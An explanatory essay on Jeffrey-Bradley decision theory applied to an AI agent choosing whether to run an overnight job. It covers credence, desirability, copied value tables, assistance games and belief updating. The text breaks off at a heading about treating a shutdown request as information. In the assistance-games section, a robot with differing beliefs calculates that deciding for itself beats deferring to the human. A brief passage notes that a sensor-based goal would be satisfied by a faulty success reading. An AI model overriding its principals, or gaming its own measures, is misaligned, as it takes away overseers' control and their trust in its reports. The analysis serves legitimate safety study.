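# Representing an AI system's preferences when its probabilities change

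## Credence, utility and desirability

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard theory explains an agent's preferences by what it values and how probable it thinks each possibility is. For example, a person who dislikes getting wet carries an umbrella when she thinks rain is likely and leaves it at home when she doesn't. Her preference about the umbrella changes, but her dislike of getting wet stays the same.

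An AI system's preferences can change even when its values stay constant, because training, new data or a new setting can shift the probabilities on which it acts. An operator who sees only that a system now accepts a job it used to decline cannot tell whether its values or its probabilities have changed. Distinguishing the two requires a notation that records them separately and a rule for combining them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey supplied both in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965.

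### The basic terms

For example, an agent that manages computing work might have to decide whether to run a long job tonight, knowing that the backup power may fail. X is the proposition that the job runs, and A is the proposition that the backup power works. A proposition is anything that can be true or false.

The agent's credence in a proposition is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it gives to that proposition. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a rough illustration using a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The bet is worth about 80p to someone whose credence in rain is 0.8. The agent in the example has credence 0.5 in X and 0.5 in A, and it treats the two as independent, so learning whether the job runs would not change its credence about the power.

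An outcome is a description of how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. This agent cares only about the job and the backup power, so there are four outcomes. Each has an outcome utility, a number that measures how much the agent values it.

| Outcome | Credence | Outcome utility |
|---|---|---|
| Job runs, backup works | 0.25 | 10 |
| Job runs, backup fails | 0.25 | −10 |
| No job, backup works | 0.25 | 2 |
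| No job, backup fails | 0.25 | 0 |

Outcome utilities do not depend on credences, because an outcome already settles everything that matters to the agent, and no further fact could make it better or worse than it looked. Utility covers whatever motivates the agent, not just pleasure or welfare. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. The outcome she picks has the higher utility for her, regardless of its effect on her wellbeing.

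The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that option. Running the job has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. Leaving it alone has expected utility 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The theory's central claim is that a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so this agent should leave the job alone.

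That ranking is a preference. Economists often define preference in terms of choice, and philosophers more often in terms of judgement. Richard Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, combines the two by defining preferring one thing to another as judging it better, all things considered, in a way that disposes one to choose it when both are available. Bradley also limits the claim about expected utility to agents who know their options and have reached definite judgements about every relevant probability and value. For other agents, he regards the theory as inapplicable rather than false. Few real decisions meet these conditions, but the overnight job was constructed to meet them.

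### The desirability of a proposition

Expected utility puts a value on options. An agent also has a stake in things it cannot choose, such as whether the backup power works, and Jeffrey's notion of desirability covers those too. The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the outcomes in which it is true, weighted by their probability given that it is true. For any proposition Q in which the agent has some credence above zero,

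Des(Q) = Σ u(w) × Cr(w | Q)

Here the sum runs over all outcomes w, u(w) is the utility of w, and Cr(w | Q) is the agent's credence in w given Q, which equals Cr(w and Q) divided by Cr(Q). Outcomes in which Q is false have weight zero, so they add nothing to the sum.

Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, obtains this sum from a rule of Jeffrey's about two propositions Q and R that cannot both be true:

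Des(Q or R) = Des(Q) × Cr(Q | Q or R) + Des(R) × Cr(R | Q or R)

If Q and R are incompatible, the probability of "Q or R" is the sum of their probabilities, but its desirability is a weighted average of their desirabilities. For example, if two parks would suit you equally well for a picnic, hearing that it will be in one or the other is as good as hearing that it will be in the first, not twice as good. The weights are the probabilities of Q and R conditional on "Q or R". Unconditional weights would give every improbable proposition a desirability near zero, even though an event can be both very unlikely and very bad.

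The proposition "the job runs or the backup works" shows the calculation at work. It is true in three of the four outcomes, each with credence 1/3 once the fourth is out, so its desirability is (10 − 10 + 2)/3, or about 0.67. The propositions that matter most for the example have these values:

| Proposition | Desirability | With the certain proposition at zero |
|---|---|---|
| X (the job runs) | 0 | −0.5 |
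| not-X (no job) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A (backup works) | 6 | 5.5 |
| not-A (backup fails) | −5 | −5.5 |
| The certain proposition | 0.5 | 0 |

For the two options, desirability here equals expected utility. Working backup power has a desirability of 6, halfway between 10 and 2, because the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will run the job. If the agent were certain it would not run the job, the desirability of backup power would be only 2. Desirabilities therefore depend on credences even where the utilities of outcomes are independent of them.

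The last row shows the certain proposition, which is true in every outcome, for instance "the job runs or it does not". Its desirability, 0.5, is the average over everything the agent thinks possible, so it measures how good the agent expects the night to be before it learns anything more. Jeffrey proposed setting this value to zero, so that positive numbers mean good news and negative numbers mean bad news. Subtracting 0.5 from every desirability gives the right-hand column. Bradley (2006) makes the zero an axiom in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* and notes that Jeffrey usually adopted it as a convention of scale.

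While credences stay the same, the choice of column doesn't affect what the agent should do, because not-X is more desirable than X by 1 in both. When credences change, the value of the certain proposition generally changes too, and we can then measure desirabilities on either of two scales. The fixed scale keeps the same outcome utilities before and after the change. The re-zeroed scale shifts them again after every change so that the certain proposition always has value zero. Philosophers have disputed whether the choice of scale matters beyond bookkeeping.

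### What three classical theories assign value to

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assigned value to lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a given probability attached to each. If acts that yield the same lottery are equivalent, comparing acts amounts to comparing lotteries, as the review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms exactly when utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. Earlier critics such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose challenge *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, had held that people's choices were the only secure foundation for talk of utility. The theorem gives a utility such as 2 a meaning in terms of choices. The agent values "no job, backup works"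 at 2 if it is indifferent between that outcome for sure and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. The probabilities are part of the lottery and not the agent's opinions, so an agent that revises its estimate of the backup power faces a different lottery.

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), assigned value to acts, which he treated as functions from states of the world to consequences. States are the features of the world outside the agent's control, and consequences are what it cares about. Credences attach to states and utilities to consequences. Savage derived both from the agent's preferences among acts, so nobody has to supply the probabilities in advance. In the example, A is a state, so it has a credence but no utility of its own. Bradley objects that this separation demands a lot of whoever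 describes the problem. Act and state together must determine the consequence, the states must be independent of the acts, and the value of a consequence must not vary with the state in which it occurs. An analyst can usually meet any one of these conditions, but meeting all three is hard because the first is easiest to meet with coarse descriptions of consequences and the last calls for fine ones.

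Jeffrey treated acts, states and consequences all as propositions and assigned value to propositions, so credence and desirability apply to the same objects. An act is a proposition the agent can make true at will. Whether a proposition is a state or a consequence depends on the agent. In Bradley's example, rain is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman with a rain dance. Ethan Bolker worked out the mathematics, so the theory is often called the Bolker-Jeffrey framework. It is still used for problems about changing attitudes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), for example, uses it to study how an agent refines its values. When an agent's credences shift, the framework lets us track the value of the proposition A as well as the values of the agent's options.

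Savage's and Jeffrey's theories can be compatible. Bradley argues that each restricts a more general theory to its own range of prospects, and in the overnight example both give 0 for running the job and 1 for leaving it. They disagree when an act is evidence for a state it does not help cause. Jeffrey's formula counts that evidence for or against the act, which causal decision theorists reject. The example avoids this problem if the job also has no causal effect on the power supply.

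### Ascribing utilities to an AI system

Preference, understood as a disposition to choose, requires very little psychology, and Bradley notes that researchers have applied decision theory to animals, plants, machines and groups on this basis. But the claim that an AI system has certain utilities can mean two things, and each needs different support.

A utility function can be a specification. A designer writes down a utility for each outcome, and the program computes expected utilities from that table and acts on them. The numbers for the overnight job are specified in this way, so asking whether the agent "really" has them would misunderstand the example. Training a system towards a specification is less simple, because the training can fail. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers chose a utility function with a set degree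 of risk aversion and fine-tuned an open model towards it by further adjusting the model's weights. They found that the model's choices then matched the target closely.

The statement can also be a description that an observer fits to the system's behaviour. Bradley thinks this is appropriate when the states attributed to the agent play the right causal role in producing its actions. In his example, an animal prefers green food to red, and the green food happens to be the edible food. An explanation based on edibility fits every choice the animal makes, although the animal is choosing by colour. A description can therefore fit an agent's past choices but mislead an observer about what it would do in other conditions, such as if someone dyed the food.

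Evidence from language models supports the need for caution. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language models acting as blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of non-tied comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models directly to make an effort did improve the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

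The fitted utilities described one kind of choice very well but did not predict how hard the models tried. This does not show that the models value nothing, since a model that gave little credence to the sponsor's promise would have had no reason to try harder. Promises of harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, which suggests that the models were not simply ignoring the text about consequences. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models.

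A fit can also fail earlier, because no single utility function reproduces the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large and persistent inconsistencies when six language models gave numerical estimates of a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, but anyone who fits utilities to a model's own choices also assumes consistency and has the same reason to test it. Some inconsistency may come from the way an agent turns preferences into choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate one set of parameters for a model's preferences and another for the imperfect process that turns them into choices.

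None of this is in doubt for the overnight job, because the four utilities are given. If a maintenance report or further training moves the agent's credence in working backup power away from 0.5, while the utilities stay at 10, −10, 2 and 0, how do the desirabilities in the table change, and does the agent still prefer to leave the job alone?

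## Choosing what the utilities are attached to

A designer has to decide what an agent's utilities are attached to before working out how new credences change its preferences. The designer can store a utility for each complete outcome and calculate other values as needed, or assign values directly to propositions, including those that describe the agent's own actions. For the overnight job, the designer could store the four outcome utilities or only two values, one for running the job and one for not running it.

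Storing values on actions makes decisions quicker. Many reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, store an estimate of the total reward that follows each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. But that estimate is an average over what might happen next, so it contains probabilities as well as values.

### The copied-table error

Suppose the developer of the overnight agent is certain that the backup power works. She has the same outcome utilities as the agent and the same credence of 0.5 that the job will run. Their values for the two actions still differ:

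| Value | Developer (credence in A: 1) | Agent (credence in A: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| X, fixed scale | 10 | 0 |
| not-X, fixed scale | 2 | 1 |
| X, re-zeroed scale | 4 | −0.5 |
| not-X, re-zeroed scale | −4 | 0.5 |

Re-zeroing subtracts the value that each party gives to the certain proposition, which is 6 for the developer and 0.5 for the agent. If the developer copies her resulting values, 4 and −4, into the agent, it will run the job. The agent then acts against its own beliefs, even though it and the developer value every outcome identically. The two rankings are also opposed on the fixed scale, so re-zeroing is not the cause.

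Copying the table could still produce a good result if the developer has inspected the power supply, because her numbers would then reflect something the agent doesn't know. But the agent cannot separate her knowledge from her values. Suppose a maintenance report later shows that the battery is dead. An agent with the four outcome utilities can compare −10 with 0 and leave the job alone. An agent that has only 4 and −4 cannot use the report, because infinitely many sets of outcome utilities could have produced those two numbers. It would be safer for the developer to give the agent the outcome utilities and report her certainty about the power separately, as evidence for the agent to weigh.

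### Learning values from another agent's choices

A system that learns values from people's choices can make the same error without anyone copying a table. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies assistance games, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but has to learn it from the human's preferences among acts. In the standard theory, the human's value for an act is its expected utility, which combines her utilities (which the paper calls "tastes") with her credences ("beliefs"). A robot can learn the overall value of each act or try to recover the tastes alone.

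They favour learning the overall value. Splitting it into tastes and beliefs requires Savage's condition that a consequence is equally valuable in every state, and they would rather use the data to find out whether that is true. The drawback is that a robot that learns an act's overall value also takes on the human's beliefs about what the act will lead to. If the human is certain of the backup power, the robot learns that running the job is good, just as if the developer had copied her table.

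A robot that recovers only the human's tastes may combine them with its own, different beliefs. Garber and colleagues raised this problem as an objection to assistance games. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge in their reply that the human and robot may then make different decisions even though their tastes agree. In the overnight example, a human certain of A would run the job, while a robot with credence 0.5 would leave it alone.

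This matters because a central result about these games is that a robot uncertain about a rational human's utility does best by deferring to the human. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differing beliefs undermine this guarantee. If the robot defers, the human runs the job. Unless the robot treats the human's confidence as evidence about the power, it expects a utility of 0 from deferring and 1 from deciding for itself to leave the job alone. Benavoli and colleagues suggest analysing such cases as games between agents with different utilities for acts, but leave this to future work.

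The robot may also get the tastes wrong. Suppose it assumes that the human shares its credence of 0.5 and already knows three of the four utilities. It sees the human choose to run the job. At a credence of 0.5, running is better than leaving only if the outcome "job runs, backup fails" has a utility above −8. Her actual utility for this outcome is −10, so the robot will underestimate how much she minds it. To infer someone's tastes from their choices, the robot needs a reasonable estimate of their beliefs.

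### Keeping preferences out of training

Developers face a similar choice when they train a system to make predictions. They can build how bad different errors are into the training objective, or they can train for accurate probabilities and weigh the errors afterwards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that under certain conditions the second approach does at least as well as the first in every decision problem where someone maximises expected utility and the uncertainty concerns a single yes-or-no question.

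The overnight job is a problem of this kind. Running the job when the backup fails costs 10 compared with leaving it alone. Leaving it alone when the backup works costs 8 compared with running it. The best rule is to run the job when the credence in A is above a threshold, which equals the cost of wrongly acting divided by the sum of the two costs:

10 / (10 + 8) ≈ 0.56

If the costs change, the developer only has to move the threshold and can keep the same predictor.

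If learning were unconstrained, a developer could build preferences into training and get the same decisions. But data and computing capacity are limited, and developers often penalise complexity to stop a model fitting noise. Gans models training as a trade-off between the benefit of more informative predictions and the resources needed to learn them. When building in preferences reduces that benefit, the trained system draws fewer distinctions and its probabilities move closer to the average.

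For example, suppose a predictor trained without preferences gives the backup power a probability of 0.3 on half of all nights and 0.7 on the other half. The agent runs the job on the 0.7 nights, for an expected utility of 4, and doesn't run it on the others, for an expected utility of 0.6, so it averages 2.3. Now suppose training with preferences narrows the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55. Both are below the threshold, so the agent never runs the job and averages 1, which is no better than having no predictor. Moving the threshold to 0.5 would not restore the information the predictor has lost, because the power actually works on only 55% of the 0.55 nights.

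The theorem has three conditions besides the yes-or-no outcome:

- Training has to behave like the trade-off described above.
- Building in preferences has to lower the reward for more informative predictions.
- The two resulting predictors have to be comparable, so that one is a less informative version of the other.

The second condition can fail for class weighting, a common method that multiplies the penalty for errors on each class of case by a chosen weight. Gans shows that the condition holds, relative to the ordinary unweighted loss, only if neither weight is above 1. With larger weights, building in preferences can make the predictor more informative instead of less, so developers need to check the condition for the weights they use.

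The result also assumes that people can use probabilities without effort. Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. He shows that when using probabilities takes attention, building preferences into the predictor is better if the attention saved is worth more than the information lost. But a designer can often save attention and keep the information by training the predictor without preferences, then showing users a simple recommendation or a few risk categories.

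For language models, the theorem applies most directly to components such as safety classifiers, which estimate whether a reply is acceptable. Gans says that its conditions are implausible for text generation as a whole. He separately analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly. If the objective is stable and the ratings capture it correctly, this training improves the replies. If the objective changes after training, for example in how it weighs helpfulness against harmlessness, a strongly optimised model does worse than an ideal system that picks the best possible reply by the current standard. Real systems can compare only a limited number of replies, so that ideal overstates what separation would achieve in practice. Gans does not test any of these theoretical results on trained models.

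### The case for valuing propositions

The arguments so far assume that someone can list the outcomes and give each one a utility. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) challenges this assumption while staying close to standard expected utility theory. It argues against a view he calls "reductive utility", in which an agent is uncertain which complete physical configuration of the universe is real. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each configuration and must be computable.

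Real agents cannot evaluate outcomes that are complete configurations of the universe. Such a configuration specifies the position of every particle, and an agent that is a small part of the universe cannot represent even one. It can represent propositions such as "the backup power works", which leave almost everything else open. Demski therefore prefers the Bolker-Jeffrey framework. The agent's values for propositions must still obey Jeffrey's averaging rule, but the agent does not have to derive them from the utilities of complete worlds.

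Demski also rejects the requirement that utility be computable from a complete description of the world. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. A history in which nobody ever presses it has utility 0, but a program reading through that history could never return 0, because someone might still press the button later. Yet the goal makes sense, and an agent can form a credence that someone will press the button and act on that credence.

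Valuing propositions has several drawbacks. There are far more propositions than outcomes. The four outcomes of the overnight job give 15 propositions that could be true. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million outcomes, and the number of propositions has over 300,000 digits. An agent can store values for only a tiny fraction of them. It also has to keep the stored values consistent whenever its credences change, which it doesn't have to do with outcome utilities.

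Another cost is that preferences among propositions may not reveal which part comes from credence and which from value. Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* sets out a transformation that changes both while leaving every preference the same. For the overnight job, we can start with the utilities on the re-zeroed scale, multiply each outcome's credence by 1 + 0.04u, and divide its utility u by the same factor:

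| Outcome | Credence | Utility | New credence | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job runs, backup works | 0.25 | 9.5 | 0.345 | 6.88 |
| Job runs, backup fails | 0.25 | −10.5 | 0.145 | −18.10 |
| No job, backup works | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.265 | 1.42 |
| No job, backup fails | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.245 | −0.51 |

An agent with the new numbers ranks all 15 propositions as the original agent does, but its credence in A is 0.61 instead of 0.5. An observer who saw only the ranking could not tell the two agents apart. However, the job and the power supply are no longer independent under the new numbers, so an observer who also knew that the agent treats them as independent could rule the new numbers out.

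Dropping the computability requirement also allows goals that have no best plan. If the agent wants someone to press the button but slightly prefers a later press, then whichever day it chooses, the next day would be better.

The four outcomes in the overnight example include only what the agent cares about, so Demski's argument is weaker there. His objection applies to systems whose concerns are too open-ended to list in advance.

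### When learning changes the list of outcomes

Even a manageable list can become obsolete. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that defines its goal in terms of its model of the world and then replaces that model with a better one. The old utilities may not be defined for the states in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

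Suppose the overnight agent discovers that the backup supply can also run at half power. Its table has no utility for "job runs, half power". New credences cannot supply that utility, and the agent cannot apply the expected utility formula without it.

For models with finitely many states, de Blanc proposes looking for a mapping between the new states and the old ones that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. The mapping can be probabilistic. For example, if the new outcome "half power" corresponds to "backup works" with weight 0.75 and "backup fails" with weight 0.25, it gets a utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = 5.

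An agent that also stores values on propositions has another way to fill the gap. It has already assigned the value 0 to "the job runs". Suppose it now gives full power, half power and no power credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and still regards these as independent of the job. If it stands by its old value, the utility v of running the job at half power must satisfy

0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × v + 0.4 × (−10) = 0

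so v is again 5. The two methods agree here because the new credences match the mapping. With two missing utilities instead of one, the old value would narrow the possibilities without settling them.

Both methods can give the wrong answer. Half power might silently corrupt the job's results, which the agent's owner could consider worse than an outright failure. A mapping chosen for similar behaviour may not account for this, and neither may a value the agent assigned before it knew half power was possible, so someone has to make a new judgement about what matters.

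An agent could avoid the crisis by attaching utilities only to its sensor readings, since it can keep the same list of possible readings when its model changes. But its goal would then be about the readings rather than the power supply, so a faulty sensor that always reported success would satisfy that goal.

### What speaks for each choice

Assigning utilities to outcomes is better when designers can list what matters and expect the agent's credences to change. The agent can then respond to new evidence without anyone revising its values, and agents with different beliefs can use the same table of utilities. Assigning values to propositions is better when the possibilities are too numerous or too poorly understood to list. The agent can work with the judgements it is able to make, but it must revise these values as it learns, and other agents should not copy them without the credences they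 depend on.

A designer can also combine the two by storing outcome utilities as the permanent record and keeping action values only for speed. The agent stores the action values with the credences used to calculate them. When those credences change, it discards the action values and calculates new ones. The overnight agent can work this way.

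## Recalculating preferences after credences shift

A maintenance report on the backup power directly changes the probability of only one proposition, A, but the value of the overnight agent's options depends on all four combinations of job and power. To work out its new preferences, the agent must first update the probabilities of these four outcomes to reflect the change in A. It can then use the new probabilities to average the outcomes' utilities.

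### Updating the credences

Suppose the report makes the agent certain that the backup power works. The standard Bayesian rule for such cases is conditioning, in which the agent replaces each old credence with its old credence conditional on what it has learned. If p stands for the old credences and q for the new ones,

q(X) = p(X | A)

Credences in the two outcomes with failed power drop to zero, and credences in the two with working power rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, notes that this result is correct exactly when the agent becomes certain of A and its credences conditional on A stay the same. The second condition is called rigidity.

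Evidence often doesn't make a proposition certain. For example, the agent might have only a garbled voice message from a technician, which raises its credence in A from 0.5 to 0.9. Frank Ramsey used this kind of case in 1926 to argue against John Maynard Keynes, who treated probability as a logical relation between propositions. Someone who thinks he remembers something but isn't sure has some reason to believe it, even though he has no certain premise to argue from.

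Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, now known as Jeffrey conditioning, uses a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Here the partition has two cells, A and not-A. The agent keeps its conditional credences within each cell and changes only the weight of the cells:

q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

The sum runs over the cells Aᵢ. With q(A) = 0.9, each of the two outcomes with working power gets a credence of 0.45, and each of the two with failed power gets 0.05. The credence that the job will run stays at 0.5. If q(A) is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning.

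Jeffrey conditioning is reversible as long as no cell's probability drops to zero. If the technician calls back to say the message was about another building, the agent can return A to 0.5 and recover all its old credences. An agent that had become certain of A could not do this with the same formula, because it would have no credences left conditional on not-A.

### Updating the desirabilities

Jeffrey wrote little about how preferences should follow a change of credence. Bradley extends his method with a rule for desirabilities:

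w(X) = Σ v(X and Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X) − k

k = Σ v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ) − v(T)

The symbols have these meanings:

- v is the desirability of a proposition before the change, and w is its desirability afterwards.
- X is the proposition whose new desirability the agent wants. Any other proposition can take its place.
- q(Aᵢ | X) is the agent's new credence in a cell, given X.
- T is the certain proposition, which has the value zero on the re-zeroed scale.
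- k is the amount by which the world has turned out better than the agent expected. It is negative if the world has turned out worse.

On the re-zeroed scale, the four outcomes start at 9.5, −10.5, 1.5 and −0.5, while A and not-A start at 5.5 and −5.5. The agent can then work through the rule as follows:

1. Set the new credences in the cells, which are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for not-A.
2. Calculate k, which is 5.5 × 0.9 + (−5.5) × 0.1 − 0 = 4.4.
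3. Find the probability of each cell given each option. The job and the power are still independent, so these are 0.9 and 0.1 for both options.
4. Average the old values for running the job and subtract k. This gives 9.5 × 0.9 + (−10.5) × 0.1 − 4.4 = 3.1.
5. Do the same for leaving the job alone, which gives 1.5 × 0.9 + (−0.5) × 0.1 − 4.4 = −3.1.

The agent used to prefer leaving the job alone and now prefers to run it. The change comes from its beliefs, since the outcome utilities are still 10, −10, 2 and 0. The preference reverses when the credence in A passes the threshold of about 0.56 calculated earlier.

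| Proposition | Re-zeroed, before | Re-zeroed, after | Fixed, before | Fixed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (the job runs) | −0.5 | 3.1 | 0 | 8 |
| not-X (no job) | 0.5 | −3.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| A (backup works) | 5.5 | 1.1 | 6 | 6 |
| not-A (backup fails) | −5.5 | −9.9 | −5 | −5 |
| The certain proposition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.9 |

The fixed scale makes the meaning of k easier to see. Before the message, the agent expected the night to be worth 0.5. Now it expects 4.9, a gain of 4.4. The re-zeroed scale subtracts this gain from every proposition's value so that the certain proposition stays at zero. A therefore falls from 5.5 to 1.1, since working power is less of a surprise at a credence of 0.9.

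The ranking is again the same on both scales, and running the job is better than leaving it by 6.2. A program that only chooses between options can skip k and average the outcome utilities. It needs k if it also compares desirabilities with zero, for example to decide whether news is good or bad.

If the agent became certain of A, k would be 5.5, and the two options would have values of 4 and −4. These are the developer's values from the copied-table example, so an agent that shares her certainty about the power also shares her preferences.

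### Two ways for a belief to change a preference

New information can change the consequences the agent expects from an act. In Bradley's example, someone learns that red wine, but not white, lowers the risk of a heart attack, and may then come to prefer red. When a consequence becomes more probable given an act, the act becomes more desirable if the agent prefers the act with that consequence to the act without it.

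Suppose the agent in the overnight job example learns that a technician comes in whenever the job runs and can usually start the backup by hand. The agent's credence in A given X rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but its credence in A given not-X stays at 0.5. On the fixed scale, the value of running the job rises from 0 to 8, and the value of leaving it alone stays at 1.

Information can also concern a background condition that the act doesn't affect. In another of Bradley's examples, a man with hay fever is going to a friend's house for lunch. He enjoys eating outside when there is little pollen, and whether his friend sets the table outside doesn't depend on the pollen count. When he learns that the count is low, he goes from hoping to eat indoors to hoping to eat outdoors. The garbled message about the backup power works the same way. It raises the value of both options, from 0 to 8 for running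 the job and from 1 to 1.8 for leaving it alone, because working power is worth something even on a night without the job.

The effect of a higher credence in a background condition depends on how the condition changes one option's advantage over the other. Running the job is better than leaving it by 8 if the power works and worse by 10 if it fails, so a higher credence in A favours running it. In Bradley's informal statement of the principle, the effect depends only on whether the act is better than its alternative when the condition holds. This gives the right answer for the lunch, but not for an act that is better whether or not the condition holds. If running the job were better by 1 with working power and by 5 without it, raising the credence in A to 0.9 would lower the re-zeroed desirability of running it from 1.5 to 0.7, so the agent would still prefer to run it, but by less.

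### The rigidity condition

Bradley's rule needs rigidity for desirabilities as well as for credences. He defines the desirability of X conditional on A as

v(X | A) = v(X and A) − v(A) + v(T)

This is the value X adds, supposing A is true. Running the overnight job with working power is worth 9.5 and working power is worth 5.5, so the job given working power is worth 9.5 − 5.5 + 0 = 4. Bradley compares this with a picnic, which is worth more in sunshine. The value of a sunny picnic is the value of the sunshine plus the value of the picnic given that it is sunny.

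Conditional preferences follow the same pattern. The agent prefers to run the job supposing that the backup power works, and to leave the job alone supposing that the backup fails. These conditional preferences are the same at a credence of 0.5 as at 0.9. The overall preference reverses because the agent now gives more weight to the supposition that the backup works. Bradley's everyday case is a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. After phoning to ask, she can adopt the conditional preference that fits the answer.

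Bradley proves that if an agent's conditional preferences given each cell stay the same, we can represent its new attitudes as the result of generalised conditioning on its old ones. This means Jeffrey's rule for the credences, together with

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the Bolker-Jeffrey axioms before and after the change, and that its desirabilities have no upper or lower bound. The second assumption removes the ambiguity described earlier, where different credences and utilities produced the same ranking. The overnight job has only four outcomes, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. But we already know the agent's credences and utilities there, so the formula follows by algebra from rigid conditional desirabilities.

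The formula still contains the new values of the cells, w(Aᵢ), which rigidity does not determine. Suppose the agent came to value working power for its own sake, adding 3 to the utility of both outcomes in which the power works. All its conditional preferences would stay the same, so an agent can satisfy rigidity even though its utilities have changed. Bradley therefore adds the principle that a change in the probabilities of the cells should not change how much better one cell is than another. For example, if a lecturer would much rather teach decision theory than introductory logic, her preference should not weaken when she hears a rumour about which course she will get. Subtracting k from the value of every cell respects this principle, since working power is better than failed power by 11 both before and after the message.

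Rigidity is plausible because a comparison made on the supposition that A is true already takes account of whatever difference A makes, so it should not depend on how strongly the agent believes A. Bradley regards this argument as inconclusive, because an experience that changes the agent's confidence in A may also change what the agent thinks is probable given A.

*Conditional desirability* (Bradley 1999) draws a related distinction between an agent's conditional attitude, which is part of its current state of mind, and the attitude it would have after learning that the condition is true. The two usually match, but they don't have to. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (Bradley 2005) concludes that the conditioning rules are tools for making judgements, not valid rules of inference.

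### When rigidity fails

An experience can change an agent's other beliefs and desires in ways that do not follow from the fact it learns. Bradley's examples are learning about the effects of alcohol by drinking too much and learning that there is a snake in the house by stepping on it. Fine-tuning a model may have a similar effect. If a developer trains the overnight agent on records of power cuts, the training could change how the agent compares the outcomes as well as how probable it thinks they are. The rule describes only the part of the change that the information justifies.

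Evidence can also change conditional credences. Bradley was told that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb anyone who disturbs it. This raised his credence in an attack given that there were young, but gave him no reason to change his mind about whether there were any. Ordinary conditioning handles such information badly. Suppose the overnight agent hears that the backup power will work if the job runs. If it conditions on "no job or the backup works", three outcomes remain, each with a credence of 1/3, so its credence that the job will run falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though it has no reason to lower that credence.

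For these cases, Bradley uses a rule he calls Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. The agent changes its credences in the possible consequences of X given X but keeps its credence in X the same. The technician example works this way, and the rule for desirabilities still applies if the partition separates "job runs, backup works", "job runs, backup fails" and "no job".

Too coarse a partition can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the technician comes in only on nights when the job does not run. The agent's credence in A given not-X rises to 0.9, its credence in A given X stays at 0.5, and its overall credence in A is 0.7. If the agent applied Jeffrey's rule to only the cells A and not-A, with 0.7 as the new credence in A, it would value running the job at 4 and leaving it alone at 1.4 on the fixed scale. The correct values are 0 and 1.8, so the agent would run the job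 by mistake.

The agent's predictions about its own acts cause a further problem. Someone who learns that taking the bus would make her late becomes less likely to take it, so a change in her credences about the act's consequences also changes her credence in the act. The overnight agent may likewise expect to run the job once it prefers to. If its credence in X rises to 0.95, its credence in X given A rises too, which breaks rigidity for the cells A and not-A. Working power is now worth 9.6 on the fixed scale instead of 6, because the agent expects to use it. The choice doesn't change, since running the job is still worth 8 and leaving it alone 1.8.

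In other cases, the preference depends on a prediction. Bradley imagines declining an invitation to join friends at the seaside because they will probably go sailing, which he dislikes. He then hears on the radio that no boats are launching, which makes the trip look attractive. But his friends, who are keen sailors, have probably heard the same news and may well stay at home. He would rather be at home than at the seaside alone, so he doesn't go.

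Bradley handles this in stages. He first updates on what the trip would be like if his friends went, then works out how the news would change their preferences. He uses that to revise his credence that they will go, then conditions again on the result. He gives no general formula for predicting the friends' choice, and doubts that there is one.

### A request to shut down as information

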